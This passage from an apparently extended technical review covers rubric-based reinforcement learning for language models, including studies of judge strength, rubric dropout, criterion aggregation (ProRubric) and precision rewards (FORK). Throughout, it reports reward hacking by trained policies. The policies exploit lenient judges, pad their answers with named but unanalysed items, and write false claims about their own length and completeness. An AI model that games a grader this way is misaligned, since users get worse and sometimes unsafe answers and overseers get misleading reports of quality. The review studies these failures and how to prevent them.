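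The shared rubric succeeded where Gunjal and colleagues' generic rubric had surprisingly failed, in medicine and science, so sharing a rubric is evidently not a problem in itself. Likely reasons for the success are that Wu and colleagues' system wrote each shared rubric for one domain after analysing actual responses, that they used a stronger judge, and that their starting model was already instruction-tuned. Constant revision is not the main reason, because a shared rubric that stayed fixed from the start still reached 38.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 33.7 on HealthBench.

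WritingBench is the only test on which the shared rubric did better than prompt-specific rubrics. Wu and colleagues suggest that broad criteria for style and quality apply to most writing, whereas science questions and exact instructions each have their own requirements. The shared rubric also did better on WritingBench, by 75.0 to 73.8, when they repeated the training with Qwen3-4B. But prompt-specific rubrics did slightly better on Creative Writing v3 with both models, so the explanation does not fit all writing. The shared rubric may also have done better on WritingBench because the system revised it at every step, but revised a prompt's own rubric only when that prompt came up again.

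Training Qwen3-4B on instructions barely changed its IFEval score, which went from 80.9 to 81.2 with prompt-specific rubrics. Its IFBench score rose from 22.7 to 33.2 and its InFoBench score from 81.6 to 90.2. Wu et al. attribute the small change on IFEval to a ceiling effect, since the starting model already did well on it. He et al. also describe IFEval as saturated, which is plausible because their model started at 89.9.

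A model that scores 80.9 on IFEval should still be able to improve, since Weng and colleagues' reward with code checks raised the score of a model that started higher. IFEval scores may rise only a little when a judge gives the reward, but more when a program does.

Wu and colleagues tested each policy only in the domain where it was trained. The GPQA-Diamond gain is transfer across formats, and the other gains are on benchmarks similar to the training prompts. Even transfer to similar benchmarks can fail. In their comparison, the policy trained with Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists scores 28.2 on IFBench, the same as the starting model.

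## How scores on new prompts fall when training continues

A policy can lose some of its gains on new prompts if training goes on too long. When the training judge is weak, its scores keep rising, while scores from a stronger reference judge rise, level off and then fall. Two 2026 studies from Scale AI tracked this by re-grading policies throughout training. The loss was about a fifth of the gain on HealthBench in one study and more than 20 points on ResearchQA in the other.

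### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, one for each combination of prompt domain (medical or science) and training judge (weak or strong). The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used in their main experiments, and the strong judge was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics.

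On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% in both subjects for GPT-OSS-120B. When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, it was usually too generous. The gap was smaller in a separate comparison with medical experts' verdicts, where GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. So the weak judge looks only a little worse on ordinary responses, but during training the policy can learn to write the kind of response that this judge wrongly credits.

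Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the exploitation rate. Among the criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit, it is the weighted share that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)} J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one, and $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it at $t$.

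Suppose that between two checkpoints, the training judge begins to credit three more items for the boric acid question: $K_{sp}$ (weight 0.7), emulsifiers (0.7) and further examples (0.3). All three reference judges reject the emulsifier item because the response mentions emulsifiers without explaining their effect. Two of the three reject the $K_{sp}$ item, and all three accept the examples. The exploitation rate is conservative because it counts only items that all three judges reject, so here it is 0.7/1.7, or 41%. If it also counted items rejected by a majority, it would be 82%.

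With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of undeserved credits would rise even if the policy weren't learning to exploit the judge, because once real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are deserved while the judge's random errors continue. The scores are more direct evidence. In medicine with the weak judge, the reference judges' score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. In science, the reference score rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then barely changed. So on prompts like those in training,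 the later steps mostly brought no improvement and did only slight damage.

### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, the training judge gave credit that all three reference judges rejected in 53,447 cases. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each error and a smaller model sort the explanations. Three kinds were about equally common:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. For example, it listed items that the criterion wanted explained.
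- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated, because it could be inferred from the context.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a general mention of the topic, in place of the exact claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

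None of these errors is tied to a subject, so a policy that learns to exploit them in medicine might also exploit them in history. Neither Scale AI study tested this, because each trained and tested within one broad field.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder form of exploitation. Before reinforcement learning, the policy was trained to imitate science answers from a larger model that could see the rubrics. Later its responses began to include claims about their own success, such as being at least 7,000 words long and covering the whole derivation. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of responses. When the same judge re-graded the flagged responses and was told not to accept these claims as evidence, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

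A second policy's score barely fell, from 0.894 to 0.889. In its first training stage, this policy had learned to match the larger model's token probabilities instead of copying its complete answers. So this kind of exploitation depends partly on what the policy learned before the rubric rewards began. Better instructions can also make the same judge much harder to exploit.

### HealthBench scores by training step

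Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table gives scores in percent.

| Step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 1.5 points, about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score stayed close to its peak. Each column comes from a single training run, so the small decline could be partly due to chance, though every later checkpoint was below the peak. Even at step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge scored 6.3 points above the starting model, so most of its gain on HealthBench was not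 an artifact of the training judge.

The measured benefit of a strong judge depends heavily on the training step. The strong judge's lead was 1.0 point at step 200 and 3.9 points at step 450.

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal of when to stop. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, and then computed how probable those responses were with and without the rubric:

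$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is one of these responses, and each $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token under the current policy. A $\Delta$ near zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the reference judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint in each run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

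### What judges prefer without a rubric

Even an accurate judge can enforce only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the starting model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, show where the policy got worse:

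| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Scores on new prompts probably fall because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards including something, and under 9% rewards being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of correctness and omission criteria they met from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became almost three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations do not establish the cause.

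However, the comparison without rubrics favored concise, accurate answers. The judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. Doctors or patients might give completeness more weight, but no people took part in the comparison. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study did prefer the trained policy's plans, although that training had a strict word limit.

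On HealthBench's own prompts, the preference for the starting model was much weaker. Of the 718 prompts that had a clear winner whether or not the judges used rubrics, the judges without rubrics chose the starting model on 407, or 57%. The average overall rating fell by only 0.24. Responses to HealthBench's prompts became 1.7 times as long, so the judges had less padding to object to.

Scores fell further when the training judge was weaker. The overall rating on medical prompts fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, compared with about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar problem to how rewards add up criteria. It also reports that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

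### A peak near step 240

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger declines. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Meanwhile, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

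A separate policy trained on science prompts did worse. Its reference score on ResearchQA peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600. That fall is nearly twice the largest gain Rezaei and colleagues obtained on ResearchQA with GRPO (11.3 points), so the policy was probably worse at step 600 than before training. Its late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

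The ResearchQA scores cover only 368 questions because the other 335 in the validation set also appear in RubricHub's science training prompts. Rezaei and colleagues trained on the same collection, so unless they removed the shared questions, some of their gain on ResearchQA may come from prompts the policy was trained on, though with different rubrics.

A judge that always scores too high or too low would shift the whole curve up or down, but this could not make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. A reference judge that gives lower scores to the style the policy drifts towards could still produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to the templates as evidence that the responses really got worse.

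Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a judge's bias can cause such a decline in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases by adding a bonus to the rubric reward whenever a response had a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The total reward then kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

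On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the starting model and 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias. General benchmarks might not show this kind of damage. When the same bonus was part of training on instruction following, the score on a test of exact instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but the Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

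### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues suspected that the policy finds shortcuts because the same criteria earn credit at every step. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, hides a random part of each rubric when computing the reward and chooses a new part at the next step:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ and $c_k$ are a criterion's weight and verdict, as before, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it is hidden. At least three criteria count at every step. Tests use the full rubric.

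Suppose one step hides the boric acid rubric's items on $K_{sp}$, emulsifiers and further examples, leaving weights that add up to 3.6. The response that misses only the correct answer then earns 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, and the one that meets just the two essential items and the pitfall item earns 2.9/3.6, or 0.81. With the full rubric, the wrong response was ahead by 0.81 to 0.55. But another step may hide the item for the correct answer, and the wrong response would then earn full marks, so dropout doesn't favour correct answers on average.

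Every response to a prompt is scored with the same criteria hidden, because GRPO compares the responses with each other. If the hidden criteria differed, two identical responses that fail only the correct-answer criterion could earn 1.0 and 0.72, and training would reinforce one and discourage the other. Hiding the same criteria also gives every score in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

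If a fraction $f$ of the criteria is hidden, a response's lead over its group, before that division, has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

$u_{\text{full}}$ is a response's lead in weighted points under the full rubric, and $\delta_k$ is its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose two responses each lead by one point, the first because of a single criterion and the second because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If half the criteria are hidden at random, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The training signal is therefore less reliable for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation. The same noise would affect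 a response that stands out only by getting the main answer right.

The table gives reference scores in percent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Policy | Peak, full rubric | Later, full rubric | Later, 30% hidden | Later, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
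| | Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout over ordinary training are 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain is doubtful because Yang and colleagues repeated the run behind it, with Qwen3-4B and half the criteria hidden, and averaged 23.1, slightly below ordinary training. The ResearchQA gain is more convincing because dropout helped in all six comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was more than six points at both fractions of hidden criteria.

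Dropout mainly slows the decline. It changed the peak scores by less than a point on HealthBench-Hard and by at most 3.3 points on ResearchQA. In every row of the table, the peak score from ordinary training is higher than the later average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a reference judge, and picking the best of about 30 noisy evaluations slightly overstates the peak score. Still, a team that can use such a judge would probably gain more from stopping near the peak than from dropout alone.

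On HealthBench-Hard, hiding 20% to 50% of the criteria helped Qwen3-8B somewhat, but hiding 60% lowered the later average by 0.5 points, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, lowered that average by 1.2 points.

Rubrics often include several criteria for the same requirement, so hiding single criteria may leave a near-copy in place. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides such groups together. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weak repeat run. In the earlier pair of runs with the same model, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

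Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, instead added a second judge that rates each response without a rubric. If the rubric score is much higher than that rating, the response has less influence on the update. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical collection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers on HealthBench-Hard. At one shared checkpoint, their policy scored 31.7% and the ordinary GRPO policy 27.1%, although GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO policy slightly higher. One checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether the second judge raised the peak score or only delayed the decline.

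### Why the checkpoint and the judge matter

Training with a weak judge can still produce real gains on new prompts, as it did for all four of Rezaei and colleagues' models. But they tested each policy at the checkpoint with the best GPT-5.4 score on prompts from its training domain, so their results don't show whether scores fell later. If Yang and colleagues had tested only at step 200, they too would have reported good results on ResearchQA.

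Choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score is riskier. In *Autorubric* (2026), the score on 81 test prompts was highest at step 25 of 50. By then, the number of perfect responses had risen from 21 to 30 when graded by the training judge, but only from 25 to 26 when an independent judge graded newly sampled responses.

The choice of training judge affects scores even on tests that no judge grades. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on RaR-Science with the same rubrics but five different judges. Accuracy on half of GPQA-Diamond's questions, averaged over five runs, ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. That 6.1-point difference is about as large as the gain from science rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

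On HealthBench, all five of the medical policies that Liu and colleagues trained beat the starting model when they could write up to 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge scored 20.8% and the starting model 26.6%, because 97% of the policy's responses were cut off. Whether this policy appears to transfer therefore depends on the length limit. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge that had looked strong in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

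*QUBRIC* reports that a training judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion and as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to reward longer responses.

Goel and colleagues took their machine-learning policy from shortly before the judges' scores diverged, so its gains in other fields were probably measured near their peak. Bhattarai and colleagues chose their checkpoint by the training judge's score on held-out rubrics, which would have favoured the end of training in all of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. An earlier checkpoint might have done better on GPQA. Comparing step counts across studies can't show whether either checkpoint was near the peak, because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but testing a few saved checkpoints on the exams would.

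## How the way criteria are added up narrows the gains

Even with an accurate judge, a rubric reward depends on how the training code combines the verdicts on separate criteria into one number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) studied this step by training separate policies on medicine, science, dialogue and writing. With the usual weighted sum, the medical policy covered more points than the untrained model but was worse at addressing the user's problem. Other ways of combining the same criteria recovered part of that loss.

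### Coverage and appropriateness

The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 300 GRPO steps, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the training judge. Prompts and rubrics came from RaR-Science for science and from RubricHub for the other domains. The team repeated each training run three times, which few other experiments on rubric rewards have done.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the medical policies two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness uses a smaller set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that apply to many conversations. These criteria measure whether the response makes the right decision for this user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The training data contained neither set, but the coverage criteria are much more like the training rubrics than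 the appropriateness criteria are.

For the 4-billion-parameter policy, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. At 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the smaller policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

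The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge of appropriateness (4B policies) | Untrained model | After training with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, so it may share the weaknesses that the policy learned to exploit. Appropriateness scores from the other two judges fell by more than half. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but does worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

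Appropriateness also fell early in training. When the team retrained the policies and saved checkpoints, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8, with no peak at which to stop training.

### Why a weighted sum favours easy criteria

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ the criterion's weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

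$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A given rise in $p_i$ therefore adds the same amount to the reward, however hard it is to achieve. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding the patient to drink fluids takes almost none. If the two criteria have equal weights, the policy can raise its reward much more easily by learning to give the reminder.

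The incentive changes if a response earns credit for a group of criteria only when it meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward for the group is the product of the probabilities of meeting each one, so a small rise in one probability increases the expected reward by that rise times the product of the other probabilities.

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which responses meet independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If a response is rewarded only when it meets all three, the expected reward is 0.162. Raising an easy criterion's probability to 1.0 then adds only 0.018, while raising the hard one's to 0.3 adds 0.081.

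Under the stricter rule, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if none of the sampled responses meets all three criteria. With eight responses, the chance of this is 24%. It would be 88% if the probability of meeting the hard criterion were 0.02 instead of 0.2.

To check the incentive without training a policy, the team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means the same criteria, word for word, arranged in groups whose criteria must all be met together. ProRubric is the team's own method.

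| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the key recommendation lowered it. Grouping removed the benefit of naming items but did not protect the key recommendation.

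Judging errors may explain part of this. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time when the required content was deleted, compared with 93.1% when only generic statements were deleted. If the judge often misses such deletions, changing how its verdicts are combined will not help much.

### Regrouping the criteria

ProRubric rewrites each rubric once, before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and writes a paragraph describing each group. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which states when a response gets no credit for the whole group. The judge then gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

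One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria, including one for stating explicitly that the pain followed an accident. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if, for example, the response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | does not recommend urgent evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless explanations |
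| Tests to expect | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

ProRubric still adds the group weights together, so a response that never sends this patient for urgent care can lose all the points in the first group and still earn 174 of 233, or 75%. It reduces the number of items that can make up for one another from 32 to four, but gives the emergency no special protection.

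Even so, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored higher on both measures than it did with the weighted sum, with 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Its appropriateness score was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's.

### How much of the loss comes from the sum?

The team varied the reward in several other ways. The table gives average scores for the medical policies with 4 billion parameters.

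| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
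| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

The loss depends partly on how the criteria are combined. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and giving the whole checklist one overall score recovered 10.7. The second method, called implicit aggregation, also performed best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. At 8 billion parameters, ProRubric and the overall score each recovered about half the loss.

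Length alone explains little. Halving the policy's length limit made its responses 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. The responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen with short answers. Better evidence comes from a version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit, which scored 36.3 with responses almost as long as the weighted sum's.

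In the run with revised weights, the team tripled the weight of the critical criteria, gave formatting items and duplicates no weight, and penalised needless tests. This didn't help either. Giving more weight to the right criteria evidently isn't enough if the policy can't meet them or the judge can't detect whether it has.

With the weighted sum, the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to the starting model, restored most of the lost appropriateness only at 0.04, where coverage rose by just 1.8 points. With ProRubric and a penalty of 0.01, coverage rose by 3.9 points and appropriateness fell by 6.1, which looks like the best compromise in the table. At a penalty of 0.04, ProRubric led by 4.3 points, narrowly missing the target of at least five that the team had set before the experiment.

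The ranking of the rewards stayed nearly the same when a different judge graded the finished policies. But Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every training run, so errors by a weak training judge could explain some of the loss. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar reversal with a stronger training judge.

The paper attributes ProRubric's remaining 17-point loss to adding scores across groups of criteria. But in its own run with a single group, where there is nothing to add across groups, appropriateness was 36.9, practically the same as with several groups. Something else must cause most of the loss.

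A likely cause is what the rubrics leave out. Adding one criterion that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised the appropriateness score of the model trained with the weighted sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. The team doesn't count this as part of its method because the criterion covers nearly what the test measures. That is a fair reason, but the result still shows that a weighted sum can work better when the rubric includes the right criterion. The new criterion also carried a lot of weight, between a sixth and a third of the total.

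### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, also blame what the rubrics leave out. They describe the usual reward as a measure of recall: it counts how much of the desired content a response includes, but not how much of the response is worth including. Their reward, called FORK, adds precision, the share of roughly sentence-sized units that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, which in its simplest form is

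$$r = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Under the harmonic mean, a response with precision 0.9 and recall 0.1 earns 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy with the ordinary average. Its precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3 against 53.2), but its coverage was much lower (26.2 against 32.5). Even when the reward includes precision, an ordinary average lets the policy make up for a low score on one criterion with a high score on another.

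They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science prompts, leaving out those from ResearchQA. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The win rates come from rubric-free comparisons with the starting model.

| Reward | HealthBench coverage | HealthBench win rate | ResearchQA coverage | ResearchQA win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4 | | 48.3 | |
| Weighted coverage | 25.9 | 7.1 | 64.4 | 16.1 |
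| FORK | 25.2 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 67.1 |

The policies trained on weighted coverage nearly doubled the starting model's HealthBench score and gained 16 points on ResearchQA, yet GPT-5.4 usually preferred the starting model's answers. FORK kept almost all of the HealthBench gain and about two-thirds of the ResearchQA gain, and GPT-5.4 usually preferred its answers to the starting model's. The judge's instructions favour FORK because they emphasise conciseness and accuracy, which FORK rewards. But FORK still won 88.6% of HealthBench comparisons under different instructions.

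A gain on ResearchQA is therefore weak evidence of better answers in new fields unless a judge also compares whole answers without the rubric.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the four domains using another measure of appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked 200 responses per domain against the same four criteria: whether the response answers the main request first, adapts to the user's context, avoids unneeded or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table also shows how two edits to the untrained model's answers changed the weighted-sum reward.

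| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Many of the medical criteria require only a mention, such as stating that the pain followed an accident. A policy can earn these points by listing terms. A science criterion might require the response to derive a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and naming the quantity doesn't meet it. In science, 195 of the 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged, compared with 37 in medicine.

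Science policies can still increase their reward by adding correct material that nobody requested. On ResearchQA prompts, the share of responses that avoided unneeded material fell by 35 to 36 points after training, while the share that answered the main request first rose by one point. This loss of focus is a less serious fault than missing an emergency.

In comparisons without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether training made the science policy worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, whereas GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs with a clear winner. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower appropriateness. Medicine is the only domain in which both measures of appropriateness fell and both judges preferred the untrained model.

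The team leaves the improvement in writing unexplained. Naming items and adding substance changed the reward about as much in writing as in dialogue, so the same reasoning would predict that writing gets worse. They suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but their follow-up test gives this little support. When the amount of added material was similar, its placement made little difference to the reward in medicine and science, and the larger gaps in writing and dialogue could reflect longer edits. A simpler possibility is that extra material often improves a story or report but delays the advice a patient needs.

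The domains also differ in the form of their rubrics. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains have about 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

### Results on fixed-answer exams

The benchmark results that the team calls cross-domain do not test transfer between domains. The appendix describes one reinforcement-learning policy per domain, and the results list MedQA under medicine and GPQA-Diamond under science. The team doesn't state the pairing, but it almost certainly tested the medical policy on MedQA and the science policy on GPQA-Diamond. If so, only the format differed between training and testing.

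| Training | MedQA, 4B | MedQA, 8B | GPQA-Diamond, 4B | GPQA-Diamond, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 69.0 | 41.1 | 42.9 |
| Weighted sum | 62.6 (−2.6) | 68.9 (−0.2) | 44.7 (+3.6) | 49.8 (+6.9) |
| ProRubric | 65.1 (−0.1) | 69.9 (+0.8) | 43.9 (+2.8) | 50.0 (+7.1) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.5 (−5.7) | 67.8 (−1.2) | 36.0 (−5.1) | 31.0 (−12.0) |

After training with the weighted sum, the smaller policy answered about 33 fewer of MedQA's 1,273 questions correctly than the untrained model, and all three runs scored below that model. The larger policy's score hardly changed, which fits the flat exam scores in ConRub-Med. ProRubric avoided the smaller policy's slight drop but produced no clear gain.

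The GPQA-Diamond gains resemble those in earlier experiments with RaR-Science. At 4 billion parameters, the three runs scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, the last of which is below the untrained model's score. The gain at 8 billion parameters, about 14 questions, is more convincing, but the team didn't train a model on the same prompts with a non-rubric reward. Regrouping the criteria made no consistent difference here. ProRubric trailed the weighted sum in two of the smaller model's three runs and led in the third.

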